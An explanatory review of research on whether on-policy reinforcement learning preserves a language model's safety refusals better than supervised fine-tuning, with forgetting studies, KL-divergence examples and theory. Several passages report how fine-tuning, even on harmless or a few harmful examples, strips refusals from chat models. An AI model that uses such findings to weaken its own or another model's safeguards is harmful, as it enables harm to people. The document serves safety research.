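# Whether on-policy reinforcement learning forgets safety behavior less than supervised fine-tuning

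## Supervised fine-tuning, on-policy reinforcement learning and the loss of safety behavior

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) are the two main ways to train a large language model further after it has learned to predict text. In SFT the model learns to reproduce fixed example answers, while in RL it produces its own answers and a scoring rule rewards the good ones. Developers use both to turn a chat model into a reasoning model, which writes out its working, often at great length, before it answers.

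Chat models refuse requests for help with things like building a bomb because their developers trained them to, and later training can weaken this behavior even when the new data is harmless. It is unclear whether a model that learns to reason through reinforcement learning (RL) keeps more of its refusals than one that learns to reason equally well through supervised fine-tuning on another model's written solutions. Several studies have found that models lose fewer of their earlier abilities with RL, but this may not hold for refusing harmful requests.

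Many developers must choose between supervised fine-tuning and on-policy RL. Supervised fine-tuning takes less compute, since RL has to generate and score a fresh batch of attempts at every step. If RL better preserves a model's refusals, it may be worth the extra compute. If it does not, a developer who picks RL for safety and then skips the safety tests will release a model that is less safe than they think. Filtering the training data would not solve the problem, because ordinary mathematics problems contain nothing harmful to filter.

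### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a base model that responds to a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. A base model has also learned a good deal about weapons and fraud, and has not been trained to withhold that information.

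The next step is instruction tuning, which is SFT on a large set of requests with good answers. Models learn to refuse in the same way, from harmful requests paired with answers that decline to help. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* describes training a safe version of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on 52,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,000 or 5,000 harmful prompts, each paired with the reply that Meta's safety-trained chat model gave to it. Many developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and RL trains the chat model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Meta used both instruction tuning and RLHF for its chat model, Llama-2-7B-Chat.

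Reasoning training usually starts from a model at this stage, which already follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. "Starting model" means the model before the training under discussion.

### Harmless data, weaker refusals

The standard measure is the harmful-response rate, the share of harmful prompts to which a model gives a harmful answer. A classifier, usually another language model, decides what counts as harmful:

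harmful-response rate = harmful prompts that get a harmful answer ÷ all harmful prompts

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, collected 330 such prompts, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies forbid. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted toward the rate. A reasoning model can set out something dangerous in its working and then refuse in its final answer, so *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) evaluates both.

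Qi and colleagues further trained two safety-trained models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat, on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with answers. One pass through the data raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-response rate from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly, another harmless dataset, weakened safety somewhat less. Training on openly harmful data had a much larger effect, with ten examples raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, but the Alpaca and Dolly results show that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when nobody intends harm.

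Newer models show the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples for five epochs, and its harmful-response rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, also substantially weakened refusals in two models, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did.

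How much safety behavior a model loses depends heavily on how aggressively it is trained. Qi and colleagues generally saw more damage with larger learning rates (the size of each update) and smaller batches. In Guo and colleagues' runs, Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. They then tried LoRA, a gentler method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. With LoRA, Llama's harmful-response rate was 2.4% after training on 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000. SFT can therefore look very damaging or almost harmless depending on its settings, which affects any comparison with RL.

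It is less clear why fine-tuning removes refusals. Qi and colleagues suggested two causes, plain forgetting and a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, since practice at doing whatever the user asks may carry over to requests the model should refuse. Guo and colleagues found signs that the model keeps some of its ability to refuse. After a 100-example fine-tuning run, ten safety examples were enough to bring the harmful-response rate back to 0%. In another test, copying the safe model's final-layer activations into the damaged model restored 96.9% of the safe model's tendency to refuse. They conclude that fine-tuning disrupts the step from recognizing a harmful request to declining it but leaves the recognition mostly intact, which would make losing refusals different from losing facts.

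### One problem, two training steps

Lambert describes two core routes to a reasoning model: a large RL run, or a large SFT run on the outputs of a model already trained with a large RL run. Here, trace SFT means SFT on written reasoning, usually a stronger model's. Many authors call it distillation. The RL route uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the answer is right. One of Lambert's example problems, adding up all the prime numbers below 20 (the answer is 77), is small enough to follow through one step of each route.

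In trace SFT a stronger model, the teacher, has already written out a solution. The training program feeds that text to the student and looks, at each token (a word or piece of a word), at the probability the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. The loss adds up the penalties:

loss = − Σ ln p(teacher's next token | the problem and the solution so far)

Suppose the teacher's solution opens with "Okay", a token to which the student gives a 1% probability. That token adds −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, to the loss, while an opening token with a 60% probability would add about 0.5. The update makes the teacher's tokens more likely, and it pushes hardest on those to which the student gave the lowest probability. The student therefore learns to say "Okay" as well as how to add up primes. The update doesn't depend on whether the solution is correct, though developers often filter out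 wrong solutions beforehand.

In RLVR there is no teacher's solution, only the problem and a program that can recognize the right answer. The student writes several attempts. Say it writes four, ending in 77, 78 (it counted 1 as a prime), 75 (it left out 2) and 58 (it stopped before 19). The program reads the final number and gives a reward of 1 or 0, whatever the working looks like. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common RL algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, then scores each attempt against the others:

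A = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The average here is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the correct attempt gets a weight of 1.5 and each wrong one gets −0.5. The update makes the correct attempt more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these weights. The full algorithm also limits how much one batch can change the model. If all four attempts had been right, or all four wrong, every weight would have been zero and the problem would not have contributed to the update. The updated model then writes new attempts, and training may return to the same problem hundreds of times, whereas SFT usually makes one or two passes over its data.

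Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the two objectives side by side. With π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and E for an average:

SFT minimizes −E[ln π(y|x)], where y comes from a fixed set of answers.

RL minimizes −E[A(x,y) · ln π(y|x)], where y comes from π itself.

On-policy RL differs from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in two ways. It trains on answers sampled from the model itself rather than from a dataset. It also weights each answer by its advantage A, which can be negative and so push the model away from a bad answer, something SFT has no mechanism to do.

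"On-policy" describes where the training outputs come from. In RL, the "policy" is the model seen as a rule for choosing outputs. Training is on-policy when it uses outputs sampled from the current model, and off-policy when they come from elsewhere. RLVR is on-policy and trace SFT is off-policy, but SFT is not always off-policy, because one can also run it on text that the model wrote itself. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) includes a version in which the model learns from its own correct answers, all collected before training began. Those answers start out on-policy but become less so as the model changes. RL is rarely purely on-policy either. Lambert notes that large systems generate attempts on some machines while updating the model on others, so the attempts always come from a slightly older version of the model.

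Released models tend to combine SFT and RL. DeepSeek's R1, one of the first open reasoning models, went through SFT, a long RL run, SFT on about 800,000 filtered samples and then more RL. Trace SFT and RLVR are used separately mainly in controlled experiments.

### Forgetting at matched gain

Forgetting is the loss, during training on a new task, of performance the starting model had on other tasks. Chen and colleagues define it with two subtractions:

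gain = accuracy on the new task after training − accuracy on it before

drop = average, over the other tasks, of (accuracy before − accuracy after)

Their other tasks include two safety datasets, chosen because fine-tuning often erodes safety. Averaging across tasks can hide that erosion. With five other tasks, a model that lost ten points on each safety dataset and nothing elsewhere would show an average drop of only four points. For refusals alone, the natural measure of forgetting is the rise in the harmful-response rate.

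A fair test of forgetting compares methods at matched gain, meaning the same improvement on the new task, because any method forgets less if it hardly trains. Chen and colleagues found that a smaller learning rate reduced forgetting in SFT but never reached the same accuracy on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings for each method and plotted performance on the new task against performance on old tasks. They then compared the methods' Pareto frontiers, the points where no setting improves one kind of performance without reducing the other, so that a badly tuned run wouldn't be taken to represent a whole method.

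### Measuring how far a model has moved

Forgetting is a change in test scores. Researchers also measure how far the model's behavior as a whole has moved, and for that they mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It is not a true distance, because swapping P and Q changes the result.

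Take a harmful prompt and only two possible outcomes, refusing and complying. The starting model refuses 99% of the time, and after some further training it refuses 80% of the time. Forward KL averages over the starting model's outputs:

0.99 · ln(0.99/0.80) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.20) ≈ 0.211 − 0.030 = 0.18

Reverse KL averages over the trained model's outputs:

0.80 · ln(0.80/0.99) + 0.20 · ln(0.20/0.01) ≈ −0.170 + 0.599 = 0.43

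Reverse KL is more than twice as large because the trained model now does something a fifth of the time that the starting model almost never did. Forward KL gives that behavior little weight because it averages over the starting model's responses, which were mostly refusals. Forward KL is the larger of the two when training makes a model abandon something it used to do. For example, if the starting model splits evenly between two ways of answering and the trained model uses one of them 99% of the time, forward KL is 1.61 and reverse KL is 0.64.

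A real model has too many possible answers to list, so researchers estimate KL by drawing answers from P and averaging the difference between ln P and ln Q. The answers come from the starting model for forward KL and from the trained model for reverse KL. Standard GRPO subtracts a reverse KL penalty from the objective to limit drift from a reference model, usually the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues trained without this penalty, while Chen and colleagues ran GRPO both with and without it.

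Chen and colleagues also use "forward KL" and "reverse KL" for the gap between the model and the ideal policy for the new task. SFT minimizes the forward version of this gap, and RL with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse version. Below, both terms refer to drift from the starting model unless otherwise noted.

Measured drift also depends on the prompts used. Shenfeld and colleagues compute forward KL on prompts from the new task, such as mathematics questions, and the same model's drift could be quite different on harmful requests.

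## How much each method forgets at equal gains

Most of the evidence that RL forgets less comes from two studies published in 2025. Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the best trade-off between new gains and forgetting that each method could reach on one small model. Chen and colleagues trained four models with fixed settings, then removed features of RL one at a time to see which protect old abilities. Neither study reports a harmful-response rate, so both provide only indirect evidence about refusals.

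### The best trade-offs on three tasks

Shenfeld and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, and trained it separately on math questions, chemistry questions and tool use (writing the correct call to a piece of software). RL and SFT used the same prompts. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. SFT also needs worked answers, which the math dataset did not include, so they sampled up to 16 solutions per question from DeepSeek's R1 and kept one that reached the right result, which gave them a usable solution for 96% of the questions. GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers. Only the math experiment therefore compares trace SFT with RLVR directly.

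The six benchmarks used to measure forgetting are unrelated to the new tasks, and none tests refusals. HellaSwag and Winogrande test common sense, MMLU tests general knowledge, HumanEval tests coding, IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats popular falsehoods.

The SFT runs covered five learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00009, four batch sizes, two learning-rate schedules and one or two passes through the data. The RL runs covered five learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005 and one or two updates per batch of attempts. Models within two accuracy points of each method's Pareto frontier were kept, and a curve was fitted through them. The SFT grid has 80 combinations and the RL grid 10, so SFT had more chances to reach a good trade-off.

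SFT still forgot more than RL. As RL raised accuracy on a new task, scores on the old benchmarks barely changed. How much SFT forgot depended on the task. On math, old scores fell sharply even when the gains were small. On chemistry and tool use, SFT kept some of the old abilities while its gains were modest but lost them quickly as it approached high accuracy. A developer who needs only a modest improvement on a task like tool use may therefore lose fairly little by choosing SFT. The gap between the two methods was widest in the experiment that trained on R1's reasoning.

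A model's benchmark score can drop without any loss of ability if the model changes how it formats its answers and the scoring program no longer finds them. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore also compared internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs in models that had reached similar accuracy on the new task. Their measure equals 1 when paragraphs that were close together in the starting model's representations are still close together after training. It was 0.94 for RL and 0.56 for SFT, so SFT had changed much more than the format of the answers.

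The same pattern appeared outside language, in a robot-control model that learned to pick up a can and then had to open and close drawers. In a repeat of the chemistry experiment with SFT alone on Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the larger models started from higher scores, but all three lost a substantial part of their old abilities in reaching high accuracy on chemistry.

### Gains and losses on four models

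Chen and colleagues trained two Llama models (1 and 8 billion parameters) and two Qwen models (1.5 and 7 billion) on IFEval, on MMLU and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines a few given numbers into a target number using basic arithmetic. Each training set held 10,000 to 13,000 examples, and each run made two passes over the data. For SFT, they used answers written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger chat model, and discarded the incorrect ones. For RL, they used GRPO with five attempts per prompt.

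The table gives their results for the two larger models, in percentage points. "Drop" is the average decrease over the other five tasks, and a negative drop means the average rose. REINFORCE is an older and simpler RL algorithm.

| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT drop | REINFORCE gain | REINFORCE drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
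| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 11.9 | −0.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

On Countdown, Llama 8B gained 25.5 points with SFT but lost an average of 36.4 points elsewhere, while with GRPO it gained 60.4 points and lost nothing elsewhere. Both Countdown rows and Llama's MMLU row clearly favor GRPO, which learned more and forgot far less. The IFEval rows are harder to interpret because SFT gained about seven points more than GRPO, which may explain some of its larger loss. The gains are closest for Qwen on MMLU, where they differ by one point and the drops are 14.6 points for SFT and 0.2 for GRPO.

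Chen and colleagues later added AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended conversation scored by how often a judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4's. Before training, the judge preferred Llama 8B's answers 41.6% of the time and Qwen 7B's 36.5%.

| Win rate after training on | Llama 8B, SFT | Llama 8B, RL | Qwen 7B, SFT | Qwen 7B, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 23.5 | 43.1 | 22.5 | 35.2 |
| MMLU | 11.6 | 41.2 | 19.9 | 36.0 |
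| Countdown | 0.0 | 42.0 | 0.4 | 34.6 |

A win rate of zero suggests that the model no longer holds a conversation, perhaps because it answered every request as though it were an arithmetic puzzle. Refusing is also a way of responding in conversation, so this result may be more relevant to safety than a drop in MMLU is. It does not settle the safety question, because a model that answers a request for a weapon with arithmetic has lost its refusals but would still have a low harmful-response rate.

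### What the averages leave open about refusals

The two safety datasets in the drop column are WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. Chen and colleagues give no separate score for either, and the averages set only rough limits on how far each score fell. In Llama's Countdown runs, SFT's average drop of 36.4 points over five tasks adds up to 182 points. The three ordinary tasks could account for all of that if each lost about 61 points, so even this large average does not prove that SFT damaged refusals.

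GRPO's small averages are more informative. Its average drop on Countdown was −0.5, a slight gain, so the model could have lost ten points on each safety dataset only if it had also gained 7.5 points on each of the three ordinary tasks. Practice with arithmetic puzzles might help on the MATH benchmark, but it is unlikely to help that much on general knowledge and instruction following as well. A large loss of safety in that run is therefore improbable. The IFEval run is less reassuring, because its average drop of 3.4 adds up to 17 points, enough for a loss of 8.5 points on each safety dataset.

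### Which feature of RL prevents forgetting

GRPO, as most developers run it, differs from SFT in where its answers come from, how it weights them, and its KL penalty. Both groups tested these features separately.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training objectives on the chemistry task:

| Objective | Who writes the training answers | Does it push away from wrong answers? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
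| GRPO | The current model | Yes | Little |
| 1–0 REINFORCE | The current model | No | Little |
| SFT | GPT-4o | No | Much |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes | Much |

1–0 REINFORCE gives every correct answer a weight of 1 and every wrong answer a weight of 0. In the prime-number example, the attempt ending in 77 would get a weight of 1 and the other three would have no effect. This amounts to SFT on correct answers the model has just written. SimPO is an offline method that trains on pairs of answers, making the correct one more likely relative to the wrong one. Shenfeld and colleagues used the SFT answers as the correct half of each pair and took the wrong half from another model.

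1–0 REINFORCE forgot about as little as GRPO, and SimPO about as much as SFT. REINFORCE and GRPO both train on answers sampled from the model itself, but only GRPO learns from wrong answers. They also drifted less from the starting model while reaching the same accuracy. The experiment covers one task and one small model, but it cleanly separates the effect of on-policy sampling from the effect of learning from wrong answers.

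The REINFORCE runs in Chen and colleagues' table serve the same purpose on larger models, because REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 weights answers in the same way. Some of these runs are weak evidence because a model that hardly learns will also forget little. Llama, for example, gained only 7.5 points on Countdown. The most useful run is Qwen on Countdown, where REINFORCE gained slightly more than SFT (11.9 points against 10.4) and lost nothing elsewhere, while SFT lost 29.2 points. But when Llama trained on IFEval, REINFORCE gained about as much as GRPO and forgot more than twice as much, so GRPO's weighting may help in some cases.

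The KL penalty matters less than its purpose would suggest. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with and without it and found a similar balance of gain and drop in every case except the Llama models trained on IFEval. RL also forgot little in Shenfeld and colleagues' language-model runs, which did not use the penalty.

### How fresh the model's own answers must be

Chen and colleagues tested whether the source of the answers explains the difference in forgetting by trying several versions of SFT on the model's own answers. Self-SFT, which uses only correct answers that the starting model wrote before training, still forgot much more than GRPO. After training on MMLU, the 1-billion-parameter Llama lost an average of 34.6 points elsewhere with Self-SFT, 28.9 with SFT on the larger model's answers and 0.3 with GRPO. After training on Countdown, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen lost 19.5 points with Self-SFT,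 29.5 with SFT on the larger model's answers and 0.9 with GRPO.

Iterative-SFT collects new answers from the current model at the start of each pass through the data. On the two Qwen models, trained on IFEval and MMLU, it matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT and showed mild forgetting or none. Its first pass, like Self-SFT, uses correct answers from the model before fine-tuning. The difference between the two methods must therefore build up in later passes, when Self-SFT keeps training on answers that the current model would no longer write in quite the same way.

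SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run came close to the GRPO run itself, gaining slightly less and forgetting slightly more. Shenfeld and colleagues similarly found that, in a toy image-classification task, a model trained by SFT on an RL-trained model's outputs matched the RL model on both the new task and the old one. The student did not produce its own training data in these experiments, so forgetting can stay low without strictly on-policy training. It seems to be enough that the answers come from a model that started from the same checkpoint and did not move far from it.

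This matters for trace SFT because the teacher is usually a different, stronger model. Both groups saw the most forgetting with such outside teachers, except in a few runs where Self-SFT did worse. Running RL on a model and then distilling the result back into the same starting model might avoid most of the forgetting, though neither group tested this with long reasoning traces.

### The dispute over the advantage estimate

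Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, also found that RL forgets less but explained it differently. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which accepts images as well as text, on seven question-answering tasks in a row, ranging from science diagrams to pathology slides. They measured forgetting as the average gap between a task's best accuracy during the sequence and its final accuracy, which was 10.4 points for SFT and 2.3 for GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge, the model's score fell from 47.5% to 30.6% after SFT but was 48.3% after GRPO.

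These figures do not compare the methods at equal gains, because SFT scored higher than GRPO on both the sixth task, on pathology images (62.2% against 41.3%), and the seventh. SFT may have forgotten more because it learned more. On-policy methods also did not always preserve general knowledge. Training with ReMax, an RL algorithm that compares each sampled answer with the model's most likely one, lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 12.1 points under one of two prompt formats.

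Lai and colleagues credited the way RL weights its updates. They defined the forgetting risk of an update g as

risk(g) = gᵀ F g

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly each parameter affects the model's answers on old tasks. An update has high risk if it moves the parameters on which the old tasks depend. They then derived, for a single training step under certain assumptions,

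expected risk of an RL update = variance of the reward × risk of an SFT update + error term

If the model solves a problem with probability p, a reward of 1 or 0 has variance p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. If the model succeeds once in four attempts, the variance is 0.19, so an RL update would carry about a fifth of the risk of an SFT update. If it always succeeds or always fails, the variance is zero and the model hardly changes.

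The formula fits GRPO poorly because it assumes that an answer's weight is its reward minus a baseline. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which brings the variance of the weights back to 1 and cancels the protective factor. Lai and colleagues' results are consistent with this. RLOO, an algorithm that subtracts a baseline without dividing, forgot 2.1 points, almost the same as GRPO's 2.3.

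The other two groups rejected the explanation, and both had experiments that count against it. Chen and colleagues took it as a claim about the advantage estimator, the rule that turns rewards into weights, and pointed out that REINFORCE forgets little without one. Shenfeld and colleagues took it as a claim about learning from wrong answers and pointed out that 1–0 REINFORCE also forgets little, though it ignores wrong answers.

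In a 2026 revision, Lai and colleagues adopted a broader explanation, arguing that RL skips examples the model cannot yet learn from, while SFT forces an update on every example. They acknowledged that a rigorous theory is still missing. REINFORCE is compatible with this explanation, because it learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. Self-SFT is harder to reconcile with it, because its training data also leaves out any problem the starting model never solved, yet it still forgot a great deal. Selecting learnable problems may help, but the experiments give more support to fresh answers as the main cause.

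Lai and colleagues also replied to Shenfeld and colleagues that GRPO resists forgetting even without its KL penalty. This is compatible with the rival account, which concerns how far a model drifts, whether or not the training objective penalizes drift.

Their runs do suggest that the penalty helps keep training stable. Without it, average accuracy over the seven tasks was nearly the same (59.5%, against 60.0% with it), but training became unstable on the last three tasks, and they had to restart it several times from earlier versions of the model. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in an image, the final score fell from the starting model's 86.6% to 74.2% when the model reasoned before answering. They also trained GRPO without written reasoning, and it still averaged 59.4% over the seven tasks, so RL's resistance to forgetting does not come from written reasoning.

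### Learning rate as a rival explanation

The learning rate is the most obvious rival explanation for the gap, because a high one can cause forgetting by itself. This concern is strongest for Lai and colleagues, who trained SFT at ten times the learning rate they used for RL (0.00001 against 0.000001). We therefore cannot tell from their results of 10.4 and 2.3 points how much of the difference comes from the method and how much from the learning rate. They also report single runs, because one full sequence takes about 150 GPU-hours.

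The other two studies hold up better. Chen and colleagues list one learning rate per model rather than one for each method. When they cut Self-SFT's learning rate to a tenth of its default, it did not catch up on the new task even with ten passes through the data instead of two. Shenfeld and colleagues tried overlapping ranges of settings for the two methods and compared only the best results. But in their language-model experiments, they ran SFT for at most two passes and at learning rates no lower than 0.00001, so they did not test very slow, very long SFT there.

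*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that low learning rates reduce forgetting but need many more training steps. Language models can also generate text that resembles their pretraining data, and mixing this text into fine-tuning allowed a high learning rate without significant forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues compared RL with plain SFT, so the gap they found may overstate RL's advantage over carefully done SFT. Replaying generated text may not protect refusals, however, since ordinary pretraining text contains few of them.

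### Later tests and the limits of scale

Work from 2026 mostly supports the original ranking. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares the methods on science questions with the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that Shenfeld's group used. It looks at circuits, the groups of internal components that together carry out a task. SFT learned the new task faster than RL but disrupted more of the circuits and forgot more. RL's slower learning could explain part of the difference in forgetting if the comparison stopped before RL caught up. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reaches the same ranking in a mathematical model of a simple classifier, where SFT forgets even when every example is correct, because it also fits the examples' style.

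The clearest challenge to the explanation that on-policy data limits forgetting comes from *Denser ≠ Better*, a 2026 study of SDPO. In this form of self-distillation, a model trains on its own outputs but receives a target for every token instead of one reward per answer. Although SDPO is on-policy, it forgot more than GRPO over a series of tasks and sometimes collapsed. The study found that SDPO moved the model further and could amplify formatting quirks, as teacher and student reinforced each other's habits. It concludes that on-policy data alone is not enough. This result is not evidence in favor of ordinary SFT, but it does mean that the kind of signal matters as well as the source of the answers.

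Scale is the largest gap in this evidence. None of the RL runs by Shenfeld's, Chen's or Lai's group used a language model larger than 8 billion parameters. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter model only with SFT, and they leave open what happens in the largest models. The RL runs were also short. Shenfeld and colleagues made one pass through the data and Chen and colleagues made two, whereas RLVR for a full reasoning model may reuse the same problem hundreds of times. If a model drifts further the longer it trains, runs this short will understate how much RL can make it forget.

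## Why training on the model's own outputs changes it less

Experiments so far suggest that RL forgets less mainly because it trains on answers the model has just written. Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. each use the training objectives to explain mathematically why this should help.

### How the two objectives are related

SFT minimizes −E[ln π(y|x)] over a fixed set of answers, while RL minimizes −E[A(x,y) · ln π(y|x)] over answers sampled from the model itself. In RL, the model determines both which answers are sampled and the log-probability of each, but each update takes the gradient only through the log-probability and treats the sampled answers as fixed.

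Lambert derives this form from the real goal, which is to raise the average reward, Σ π(y|x) · R(y). If ∇ denotes the slope with respect to the model's parameters, the slope of this sum is Σ ∇π(y|x) · R(y). Since ∇π equals π · ∇ln π, this is also the average of R(y) · ∇ln π(y|x) over answers the model writes. A program can therefore estimate the slope from a handful of samples, without listing every possible answer. Subtracting the average reward from R makes the estimate less noisy without changing its expected value.

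Shenfeld and colleagues show that when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the RL update is the SFT update on the model's own right answers, multiplied by its current success rate on the problem. A problem that the model solves 40% of the time therefore gets 400 times the weight of one it solves 0.1% of the time. GRPO's rescaling offsets some of this difference, but only when at least one attempt in the group succeeds.

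### The closest model that is always right

Shenfeld and colleagues' Lemma 5.1 concerns rejection sampling, which means drawing answers from a model and throwing away the wrong ones. Let p be the model's distribution over a finite set of answers, S the set of right answers and p(S) their total probability. The surviving answers follow the distribution

q(y) = p(y) ÷ p(S) if y is right, and 0 if it is wrong

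According to the lemma, this q has the smallest KL(q‖p) of all distributions that give only right answers. In other words, it is the smallest change, in reverse KL, that makes the model always right. The proof takes one line. For any distribution r that gives only right answers,

KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q) − ln p(S)

The last term is the same for every r, and KL(r‖q) is zero only when r equals q. The smallest possible drift is therefore −ln p(S), which depends only on how often the model was right before training.

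Suppose a starting model can give four answers to a question. A and B are right and have probabilities 0.30 and 0.10. C and D are wrong and have probabilities 0.50 and 0.10. The table shows several models that training could produce and how far each has drifted from the starting model, measured by KL divergence in nats (using natural logarithms).

| Trained model | A | B | C | D | Reverse KL from the start |
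|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest model that is always right | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Always writes A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Always writes B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.30 |

The first row comes from dividing 0.30 and 0.10 by 0.40, the starting model's success rate. Both right answers become 2.5 times as probable, so the drift is ln 2.5, or 0.92. The last row is what SFT would produce with a teacher who always writes B. That model is also always right, but it has drifted ln 10, or 2.30. If the teacher always wrote another right answer that had a probability of 0.001 under the starting model, the drift would be 6.9.

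SFT does not have to change the model this much. If the teacher wrote A three quarters of the time and B one quarter, SFT would produce exactly the model in the first row. But there is no reason to expect a teacher to share the student's preferences among right answers, and SFT copies the teacher's preferences along with the correctness.

### From one step to a whole training run

The lemma describes a single act of filtering, whereas RL filters and updates thousands of times. Theorem 5.2 covers the whole run. Let π₀ be the starting model, Π the family of distributions that the model can represent, and P* the set of distributions that give only right answers. If the set of answers is finite, the reward is 0 or 1 and Π is convex, then "under suitable regularity conditions" policy gradient converges to

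π† = the member of both P* and Π with the smallest KL(π‖π₀)

The proof splits each round of training into two steps. The first finds the distribution closest to the current model among those that produce only correct answers, which by the lemma means keeping the model's correct answers. The second finds the member of Π that best fits that distribution. Repeating these steps is expectation-maximization, and older theorems establish what it converges to.

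The theorem's regularity conditions are demanding. In their appendix, Shenfeld and colleagues assume that Π is an exponential family (a class of distributions with convenient geometry), that every member gives every answer nonzero probability, and that some member is always right. Taken literally, the last two assumptions conflict whenever a wrong answer exists, so the theorem is better understood as describing a limit that training approaches. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally form such a family and offer the theorem as an explanation of a tendency.

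Another condition is that each round fits the filtered answers exactly, or with errors that add up to a finite total. Ordinary training takes small gradient steps instead, which can change the outcome even in the four-answer example. Suppose the model has one adjustable score per answer and training follows the exact gradient of the average reward. At first the model samples A three times as often as B, so A's score rises three times as fast. By the time 90% of the model's answers are right, about 92% of the right ones are A, up from 75% at the start. If training continues indefinitely, B's probability approaches zero and the drift approaches 1.20 instead of 0.92.

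This is still well below the 2.30 for the teacher who always writes B, but the model has lost a right answer it used to give. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* proves that exact policy gradients keep right answers in different styles balanced, but only when the starting model has no preference among them. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports the corresponding effect in language models, where RLVR tends to reinforce whichever way of solving a problem was already most probable.

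Real training also stops before the model is always right. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) extends the lemma to any success rate. The closest model with a given success rate scales the probabilities of all the right answers up by one factor and those of all the wrong answers down by another. In the four-answer example, 90% success gives A 0.675, B 0.225, C 0.083 and D 0.017, a drift of 0.55.

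They use this to show why on-policy sampling does not guarantee small drift. In SDPO, the form of self-distillation that forgot more than GRPO, the model writes the answers itself, but at each token it learns from a copy of itself that has seen extra material, such as a worked solution. Their theorem states that the resulting model drifts at least as far as the closest model with the same success rate, and further whenever the copy's preferences differ from that model's. If the worked solution used B, the copy would steer the model toward B. A model that wrote B 90% of the time, with C and D as before, would have drifted 1.80 with the same accuracy.

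### When the model's own answers still cause forgetting

Lemma 5.1 creates a problem for this explanation. Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT method trains on right answers that the starting model wrote before training. These answers are a sample from exactly the distribution that the lemma identifies as the closest possible target to the starting model, yet Self-SFT caused far more forgetting than GRPO.

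The most likely reason is that a few samples represent a distribution poorly. Chen and colleagues drew five answers per prompt and kept the correct ones, and SFT then made two passes over them. A math problem has an enormous number of correct solutions, each with a tiny probability. Training repeatedly on three of them pushes the model toward writing those three word for word, which is far from its original distribution. RL draws new answers every time, so the quirks of one sample do not build up in the same way. This would also explain why Iterative-SFT, which collects new answers before every pass, forgot much less.

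If this is right, the benefit of on-policy training depends on continually drawing new samples as well as on their source. The lemma doesn't cover this because it compares whole distributions, not the small datasets used to approximate them.

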